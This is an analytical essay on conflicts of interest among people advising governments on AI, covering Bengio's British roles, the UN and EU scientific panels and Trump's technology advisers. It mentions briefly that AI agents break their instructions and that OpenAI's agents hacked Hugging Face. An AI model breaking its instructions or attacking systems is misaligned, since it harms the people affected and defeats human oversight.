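The report lists each contributor's institution beside their name. This identifies people who work for companies, but it doesn't show who holds shares or does paid advisory work. The 2024 article by seventeen researchers in California's AI debate had the same weakness.

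### Bengio's British roles

Bengio does not count as a company scientist because his main interests are in non-profits. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and LawZero, which works on safer kinds of AI. Kahl (2026) argues in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the British government gave Bengio several roles without showing that anyone had checked how they fitted together.

In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, to employ researchers and writers for the report. The first reason it gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair ...". The Procurement Act 2023 requires an assessment of conflicts of interest, and officials prepared one. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary of it, the minister answered that the Act required only confirmation that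 the assessment existed.

In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from governments, companies and charities and was supporting 60 projects, one of them led by Bengio at LawZero. In October 2026 another question in the Lords asked what LawZero had received, what part the board had played, and how its members had handled declarations of interest and recusals. The government said the grant was up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the part about declarations and recusals.

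Kahl stresses that he is not accusing Bengio of anything, and there are innocent explanations for each step. The report's writers had to answer to its chair, and Mila could employ them. LawZero's grant went to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. It was about one and a half times the average for the 60 projects, which is unremarkable for a team led by one of the world's best-known AI scientists. The government announced the project and named him as LawZero's founder.

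But a single official could easily have compared the roles in Kahl's main examples. They were all British, and the institute both ran the Alignment Project and housed the report's secretariat. No British department could be expected to supervise all of Bengio's roles, since he also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and advises other governments.

Bengio has an interest in governments spending more on the kind of research LawZero does, much as the seismologists of 1958 had an interest in a larger budget for seismology. Keeping the board away from individual grants doesn't deal with this, because the people who set a fund's priorities also affect who is likely to win its money. The Alignment Project published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. If the board saw the call in advance, Bengio may have influenced the criteria under which LawZero later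 won its grant. Much of the objection to that grant depends on whether the board saw the call, which a minister could easily clarify.

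## Expert panels on AI at the United Nations and in the European Union

Most countries have no equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, so they depend on international panels for an account of AI that does not come directly from the companies. The United Nations and the European Union both appointed such panels in 2026. The UN gave places to researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, while the EU accepts only experts who are independent of AI providers.

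### The advisory body of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government minister, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president of Google. The members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's work on responsible AI. They served in a personal capacity and could only make recommendations.

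The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the present panel. The report also proposed a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. The members discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

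That last choice suited Google, since an agency with inspectors would have burdened it far more than a panel that summarises research. But little evidence suggests that Manyika was responsible for it, and the American and Chinese governments would probably have refused an agency anyway. The idea of a panel did not start with him either, since France and Canada had proposed one in 2018. In the month Guterres appointed the advisory body, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also called for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel. Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in the same month as the final report.

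### From "encourages" to "requires"

The governments then had to agree on the panel's terms. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, recalls that they argued about how independent of governments the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and membership, but richer countries strongly opposed this. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, there was wide agreement on protecting the panel from big technology companies.

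The successive drafts show how the rules on interests became stricter:

| | Second revision | Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | Adopted text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by candidates | "Encourages" | "Requires" | "Requires" |
| Conflicts to disclose | "Actual, potential and perceived" | All | All |
| Limit on members | None | Two per affiliation | Two per affiliation or nationality |
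| Donations to the panel | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* did not require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure was compulsory by the fourth. The adopted version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), "requires all candidates for nomination to the Panel to provide full disclosure" of their conflicts of interest, which could include "financial, professional and personal interests that may affect ...". Members must keep their disclosures up to date after appointment.

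The negotiators also dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The National Academies committee on medical conflicts of interest had advised against such distinctions and would probably have approved. But under the adopted text, candidates are still asked to disclose conflicts rather than list all their interests, so they must first judge which of their shares, grants and friendships count as conflicts.

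The larger gap is that the Assembly did not say who would read the disclosures, whether the public would see them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. It was stricter about donors, whose contributions must be public.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate industry council, with large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI. It also proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in working groups. The Assembly adopted neither idea, so company scientists could become full members with the same say as everyone else.

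### Choosing the forty

Secretary-General António Guterres opened applications for the UN's scientific panel on AI in September 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN's office for digital technologies, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the applications. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

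The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to AP, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The panel cannot dictate anything, since its job is to summarise research without recommending policy. Lovelace also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members. This objection was stronger, because the selection criteria, such as outstanding expertise and a balance of regions and genders, left the reviewers a lot of discretion.

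Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes Ukraine's concern as a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a majority state-owned Russian bank that builds its own AI models, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Like all the panel's members, he serves in a personal capacity, but someone in his position could hardly contradict Moscow without risking his career.

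At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and advises the British government. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Seven members with ties to large technology companies

The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* and a report by Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), identify seven members with a present or past post at a large or fast-growing technology business:

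| Member | Nationality | Company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopian | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | French | Senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | German | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italian | Chief scientist of Salesforce, and a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russian | Managing director at Sberbank |
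| Román Orús | Spanish | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Jian Wang | Chinese | Founder of Alibaba Cloud, now director of Zhejiang Lab |

Wang's tie to Alibaba is the hardest to judge. He has run Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since 2023, and his UN biography does not mention whether he still owns Alibaba shares. A published declaration of interests would show whether he does.

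The total also depends on whether one counts smaller AI and data firms, which at least four other members founded or run. Vukosi Marivate, for example, co-founded Lelapa AI in South Africa, and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions in Poland. Nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google owns one in Anthropic.

The limit of two members per nationality did little to balance representation among companies. Both American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are academics. The four scientists from American companies count towards the limits for Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so the Panel has twice as many members from American technology companies as it has American members.

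These four also bring less inside knowledge of the most advanced models than one might expect from their employers. Tadesse works with governments and charities, and Barral specialises in medical imaging and robotics. Nickel, who works on alignment, and Savarese, who works on AI agents, are closer to the Panel's most disputed subjects. All four may know things about their employers' products that they are not free to tell the Panel.

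### What they could shape in the July report

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the members had full discretion over its content. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

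A company scientist therefore had no veto but could affect the wording. Ressa explained that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She meant this as reassurance that the Panel had not exaggerated. But it also means that a member could make a finding harder to keep by objecting to it, and that a few members who shared an interest could have weakened a sentence without anyone outside the Panel knowing.

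The published text shows little sign of this. It contains several findings that large AI companies would probably have preferred to leave out. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the Panel warns that such concentration could undermine democratic accountability. The Panel also finds no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and reports evidence that AI agents already break their instructions.

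Other passages are favorable to the companies. The first scientific success in the executive summary is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which the Panel credits with more than 200 million predictions and over 3 million users. Barral works for DeepMind, but AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and almost any group of scientists would have picked the same example. Findings about countries that lack their own AI could also help firms outside the United States, such as Multiverse Computing, if governments respond by paying for local suppliers.

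Company members were therefore able to influence the report, but no specific sentence can be traced to them. Dated drafts would make it possible to check for their influence.

The companies' interests were also less direct than in the vaccine contracts that caused trouble for Patrick Vallance. The Panel does not license or buy anything and may not recommend policy, but it can affect which risks governments take seriously, which matters to companies facing regulation.

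Companies also have a way into the UN system through the separate AI for Good Global Commission. The UN and its telecommunications agency planned to convene the commission's first meeting on 8 July, according to Common Dreams. The co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, whose chief scientist sits on the Panel. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is a member.

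### Missing declarations and companies' own evidence

The most detailed criticism came a week after the report, from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden. (Jason Tucker, the lead author, is not the Tucker who wrote about the chemical and biological weapons treaties.) In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, they argue that neither the report nor the Panel's founding documents show how the Panel secures its independence. They point out that it published no declarations of individual members' interests, but stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also disclose that Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel.

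Outsiders also cannot study the UN Panel the way Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied American drug advisory committees, by comparing members' votes with their financial ties. The Panel publishes a single agreed text with no record of votes, and it does not publish its members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them, even though the Panel itself warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. That criticism seems too harsh, since the estimate almost certainly comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models itself, though it often needs the companies' cooperation.

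The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* makes a more specific complaint about the report's discussion of cyber-attacks. The report's claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reportedly rest on two pages from Anthropic and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's security project, all dated 7 April or earlier. If so, the Panel missed better evidence, since Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model in April and Ressa said the report's figures ran through May. Haste is a more likely explanation than favouritism, as nobody on the Panel works for Anthropic.

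Tucker and colleagues also think the report pays more attention to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. They want the Panel to explain how it chose its topics. Bengio has warned about loss of control for years. A declaration of shares and salaries would not reveal this scientific conviction, but anyone can read what he has written.

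The same dispute arose again after the Panel published its first thematic brief in September, on the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated the incident mainly as a fault in the model, even though OpenAI had failed at security and oversight. They favor corporate liability over new technical fixes.

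The Panel's brief traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", although blaming the model would suit every AI company, including those with scientists on the Panel. It also discussed civil liability, while noting that courts would find it hard to establish causation and to decide what counts as reasonable care. Bengio's established views explain the emphasis on loss of control at least as well as company influence does.

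Some critics think warnings about loss of control also help the companies. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* calls them free advertising because they make the product sound powerful. This is possible but hard to test, because if both optimism and alarm are evidence of company influence, no report could count as free of it.

### The donors

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the Panel, according to Tucker and colleagues. The Panel lists these funders in its report but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The conservative outlet Daily Caller News Foundation reported in *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar* that the network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024.

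In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the Panel's links with donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, refers to funders of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN's acknowledgement of "conflicts" does not amount to an admission of bias.

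It is also unclear how such donors would profit from influencing the Panel. A donor with Anthropic shares gains if the company does well, but the Panel's warnings about AI agents that break their instructions are not an obvious way to raise the share price. If the warnings led to rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, a shareholder might eventually benefit, but this is speculative. The more practical problem is that outsiders cannot tell how much the Panel depends on any donor. If Omidyar supplied 40 percent of the budget, the threat of losing the money could affect what the Panel studies, whereas a 2 percent share would be trivial.

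Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling all donations so that nobody could link a donor to a particular piece of work. Pooling would help with this problem, but the Panel would still depend on voluntary money, because the Assembly asked the UN to support the Panel from its existing budget and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute more.

### The Panel's defence

The UN mainly addresses concerns about the Panel's independence by requiring members to disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, also says that members do not work on behalf of any government, company or institution. According to the UN, its staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the findings do not need UN approval.

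These arguments address fears about the UN and governments better than fears about companies. Because Barral serves in a personal capacity, Google cannot tell her how to vote, but it still pays her salary.

The co-chairs offered a stronger defence when they presented the report. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio argued that mixing evidence with policy preferences distorts the evidence, and cited the political struggles over the climate panel's summaries. Because the Panel makes no recommendations, its members have less to gain by slanting the text. Ressa said that scientists from very different countries had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions.

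She also acknowledged that the Panel depends on the companies. Developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, she said, and "everyone else gets what they choose to share". She wanted independent evaluators to have direct access. She thus conceded much of the critics' point about evidence, but her remarks also show that a panel with four scientists from American technology companies was willing to complain publicly about their industry's secrecy.

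Some of the problems may be temporary. The Panel is still working out its procedures, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Oweke notes that the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules, including those on conflicts of interest, because governments could not agree on detailed ones. This means they decide how to manage their own conflicts of interest, but also that they could publish their declarations without waiting for the Assembly.

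### What other panels require

Other scientific bodies offer several models. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates drugs for the EU, and the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts to advise on health policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research and is the body to which people most often compare the UN's AI Panel. Tucker and colleagues compare the ways in which these three handle disclosure:

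| Body | Who can see members' interests | Who manages conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone, through a searchable database | The agency, which can restrict or exclude an expert |
| WHO | The public, before meetings and reports | WHO staff, who can restrict or exclude an expert |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The same committee |
| UN AI Panel | The General Assembly did not specify | The General Assembly did not specify |
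| EU AI panel | Anyone | The EU's AI Office |

The IPCC's approach would be the smallest change for the UN, since it needs only a committee. But the IPCC has other protections that the AI Panel lacks. Its assessments take six or seven years, according to Oweke, with extensive review of drafts, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Governments can use that approval to water down the science, but the process makes it unlikely that one author's employer could influence a finding unnoticed. The AI Panel wrote its first report in six weeks, and its thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

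The EMA has stricter rules because its experts' opinions affect particular products, and a single approval can be worth billions of euros to a company. Publishing the forms has not left it short of experts, as thousands have accepted the arrangement. Tucker and colleagues want the UN to copy its openness and add a conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules.

Full recusal would be awkward on a panel that covers all of AI, but narrower rules are possible. For example, Barral could stay out of passages that assess Google's products, and Neznamov could stay out of passages on Russian policy. Members from companies could still explain technical points in writing, under their own names.

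### The EU's scientific panel

The EU needed a panel to help with enforcement as well as to write summaries. Under the AI Act, its main AI law, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules with help from a panel of up to 60 independent experts. Their tasks include developing ways to test models and advising on which ones pose systemic risks, according to the call for candidates (European Commission, 2025).

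*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the panel's powers. The experts can send the AI Office a formal alert by a simple majority if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the strictest category. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and ask the company to act. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse.

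The EU panel's powers explain its stricter rule on membership. The UN Panel's report might hurt Google's reputation, but an alert from the EU panel could start a procedure that ends in new legal duties for Google, and a rival's employee should not have a vote on that. The AI Act therefore requires experts to show their independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission repeated this condition in its detailed rules for the panel.

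Candidates must show during selection that they meet this condition. Each member then makes a public declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced that it had filled all 60 places, and it published the names.

The rule is clear about current employees of AI companies but less clear about other ties. A professor might have a grant from Google, free use of Microsoft's computers or former students at OpenAI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that AI companies had invested so heavily in universities that the Commission could not manage such conflicts of interest. It urged the Commission to choose only people without them.

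The ICCL also made a legal argument, based on a March 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court. The court ruled for D&A Pharma, a drug company, because an expert who helped the EMA assess its medicine had worked on a rival product. The judges did not accept that a group's joint opinion cancels out one member's conflict of interest. An AI company could use the same argument to challenge an alert if it found that one of the 60 experts had consulted for a competitor. The Commission therefore has a strong practical reason to check the experts' declarations carefully. Nobody in the UN system has this reason, because companies cannot sue over a literature review.

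The independence rule limits the expertise available to the EU panel. The panel cannot include anyone who currently works on training models at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and few people elsewhere have done such work at that scale. Read strictly, the rule might also exclude some academics, because the Commission's definition of a provider covers public bodies as well as companies, and several universities have released their own models.

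The Commission filled every place, so enough candidates were willing to serve. It is harder to tell from outside whether they know enough about the newest models. The EU has partly made up for the loss of inside knowledge by giving its experts a legal way to obtain information, which the UN Panel lacks. A company scientist on the UN Panel may know how DeepMind tests its models but be unable to tell colleagues, while an EU expert can ask the Commission to demand the test results. The EU's process is slower, and it works only if the experts know what to ask for.

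The AI Act also gives companies a place in a separate Advisory Forum, alongside civil society groups. The ICCL thought that if the Commission could not find enough experts without conflicts of interest, those with conflicts should join the forum instead. The forum is similar to the industry council that the Oxford researchers had suggested for the UN.

### Siemens's chairman as AI envoy

The EU's strict rule for its scientific panel does not cover everyone who advises the Commission on AI. The same week the Commission announced the panel, news broke that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had chosen Jim Hagemann Snabe as an envoy on industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens and used to run the software company SAP. According to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026), critics objected that the appointment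 gave policy influence to the same lobby that had just weakened the AI Act.

Siemens had helped to win that change weeks earlier. It had also lobbied openly, and in July 2025 the chief executives of Siemens and SAP called for the EU to revise its AI rules. Snabe cannot have influenced the change as envoy, because it came before his appointment. The appointment matters more for later decisions, such as how the Commission applies the rules to machinery and factory software, which Siemens sells.

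There is a reasonable case for choosing someone like him. European industry has been slow to adopt AI, and a former head of SAP knows why factories do or don't buy software. As an envoy he only advises, but Kennedy's 1962 rules would have kept him from advising on many decisions about industrial AI, because those decisions will directly affect Siemens.

By the National Academies committee's criteria, the Siemens chairman's conflict of interest is more serious than those of the UN Panel's company members. His company has a large stake in the subject, and he advises the Commission directly, whereas each UN Panel member has 39 colleagues who can disagree. Recusal would not help much, because he would have little left to advise on if he stayed out of everything that affected Siemens.

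## Technology investors and executives as White House advisers, 2025 and 2026

Jim Hagemann Snabe's post as a European envoy covers industrial AI. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, took advice on AI as a whole from people with investments in much of the industry. Some held government posts, and others could reach him by phone.

The most prominent adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist with a law degree, whom Trump made his part-time "czar" for AI and cryptocurrencies. Sacks resigned in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science council, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile from the Revolving Door Project, which tracks business influence on government. Jensen Huang, unlike Sacks, is a company scientist, an electrical engineer by training who co-founded the chip maker Nvidia in 1993 and still runs it. He had no government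 post in 2025 and made his case in meetings with Trump, then joined the council in 2026. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Andy Jassy of Amazon took part in the events of 2026 mainly by telephone.

### The science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is the modern successor to the committee Richard Garwin served on. In March 2026 Trump named thirteen members, most of them founders, chief executives or investors. Besides Huang and Zuckerberg, they included Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. Only John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, was known mainly for research, and he had also co-founded a quantum computing company. None of the thirteen came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,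 who worked for the AI data company Scale AI before he returned to government.

The council can only make recommendations. Garwin's committee had members from IBM and Bell, but they were mostly salaried employees, while Huang's shares in Nvidia are worth more than $100 billion. Rivals such as Huang and Su can check each other when a question affects one company, but they have no reason to when light regulation would suit them all.

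### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks did not want to leave his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Trump's team had scaled the post back for this reason. He also did not want a full-time job, which would have required formal confirmation. Sacks became an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft.

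Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government ethics memo reported by Weiss (2025). Sacks also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's AI company, xAI. By July 2025 he had begun selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds, according to Connie Loizos's article *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. But he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

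He therefore needed waivers, and the White House gave him one for cryptocurrency and one for AI in March 2025. The first covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning rules for a whole industry rather than a contract with one company, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The White House reasoned that his remaining investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his service, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

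This reasoning follows the law's first kind of waiver, but a stake that would tempt most officials can look small beside a billionaire's other assets. Shares in young companies are also hard to value because they may grow several hundredfold, as Anthropic's did. Unlike Ian Hogarth in Britain, Sacks kept hundreds of such stakes while helping make policy for the industry.

### The criticism and Sacks's reply

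Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She compared them to an advance presidential pardon because they let Sacks do what the criminal law on conflicts of interest would otherwise prohibit.

In a September 2025 letter, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether Sacks had also worked more than the 130 days a year that his status allowed. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft said that he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, but nobody had published a count. If he had exceeded it, he could have lost the right to keep taking private pay from Craft.

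Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He accused the New York Times of ignoring facts and hired a defamation law firm. The newspaper stood by its reporting. A source close to Sacks told Loizos that Craft had to clear every AI and cryptocurrency deal with White House ethics officials.

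The sales are his best argument, because someone who wanted the post only for profit would probably not have sold so much. His other main argument was that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict. This is weaker, because only someone with a financial interest needs a waiver. Trump had also dismissed the head of that office a month before the first waiver, according to The Lever.

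Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about Sacks's judgment. Bannon wanted more attention to the risks of AI, and Sacks would have held the same opinion of regulation even if he had sold every share.

That opinion had some effect. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, an idea he had shelved the first few times Sacks proposed it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's investment firm had lobbied for the same thing for months, so it is hard to say how much Sacks influenced the decision. The order may have helped the companies Sacks had invested in, but it helped nearly every other AI company too.

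### Huang and the sale of chips to China

Nvidia's chips train most of the world's large AI models, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Trump's administration first tightened the limits and then loosened them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made weaker to comply with earlier limits |
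| July 2025 | Days after Huang meets Trump, Nvidia announces that officials have promised the licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government gets 25 percent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to judge H200 applications case by case instead of presuming refusal |

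In May 2025 the administration also withdrew a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports by country. The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule.

Huang argued that the controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building AI and had given Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei a protected market and a reason to improve. He wanted Chinese programmers to keep writing software for American chips, because the company whose chips most developers use tends to set the standard for everyone else. Sacks made much the same case inside the government.

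Opponents replied that China was short of computing power and that the chips would relieve the shortage, including for its armed forces. In July 2025 twenty former officials and security specialists, among them Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the government to keep the H20 out of China. Warren and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also objected. The dispute became more serious with the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. Opponents also doubted that sales would keep China dependent, because Beijing was determined to build its own chips.

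Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He has warned about Chinese AI for years, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Companies on both sides of the debate therefore had a stake in the outcome, though Nvidia's was much easier to calculate. Nvidia earned about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, from China in the year before the H20 restriction.

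By the account Trump gave reporters in August 2025, he asked for 20 percent of the H20 revenue and Huang talked him down to 15. The larger decision to allow the sales had several possible causes. The administration was negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip, and Trump liked the idea of a payment. But the decision would probably have taken longer without Huang, since the promise of licences came within days of his visit and Trump described the matter as a deal between the two of them.

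Huang's influence also had limits. He could not prevent the April restriction, and the July reversal he won brought Nvidia few sales because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

Huang openly spoke for Nvidia, so nobody needed him to disclose his interest. Under Kennedy's distinction, he was a representative, like the chemical executives of the 1980s. But the negotiators of the chemical treaty also heard from other companies, foreign governments and military chemists, while Huang could argue his case to the president in person.

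### The order that Trump refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials then drafted an executive order that would let the government examine such models before release.

Under the May draft, which is printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, officials would design a voluntary scheme for advanced AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were advanced enough to be covered. Their developers could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the scheme could not be interpreted as a compulsory licence.

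Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives around him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Sacks played a part in this, according to nearly every account. He had left his White House post two months earlier but still attended briefings on the order that week. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he indicated then that he would not oppose the scheme. Then he called the president. One official told Lawfare that the call was "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them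 down, and that a later government could make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

The evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg is weaker. Semafor named them, along with Sacks, among those who had persuaded the White House, partly through officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026). The accounts are partly compatible, because a call on Thursday morning could have come after the decision.

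Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Another possible reason, Politico reported, was that several chief executives were sending deputies to the ceremony.

The industry was divided over the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme, while Musk and Zuckerberg were developing advanced models that it might eventually cover. OpenAI and Anthropic already shared models with government testers, so the scheme would have required less of them than of companies that did not. Sacks had sold his shares in xAI and Meta, but he still had a general interest in new models being released quickly, because many young AI companies build their products on them.

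### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes from the May draft. The government would get up to 30 days of access instead of 90, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

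According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured the 30 days, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models. Comparing the two texts supports only the 30 days as a change. The May draft was already voluntary, applied only to "covered frontier models" and contained the clause against licensing, word for word. Sacks may have fought off stricter proposals between the drafts, but the source may also have been trying to flatter him by crediting him with things already in the text.

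If the source is right about the 30 days, Sacks influenced a policy after he was no longer the AI czar. But the May draft already allowed companies to give the government less than 90 days, or none at all, so the new number mostly changed what officials could expect. It also did not address the objection Sacks reportedly made to Trump, that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

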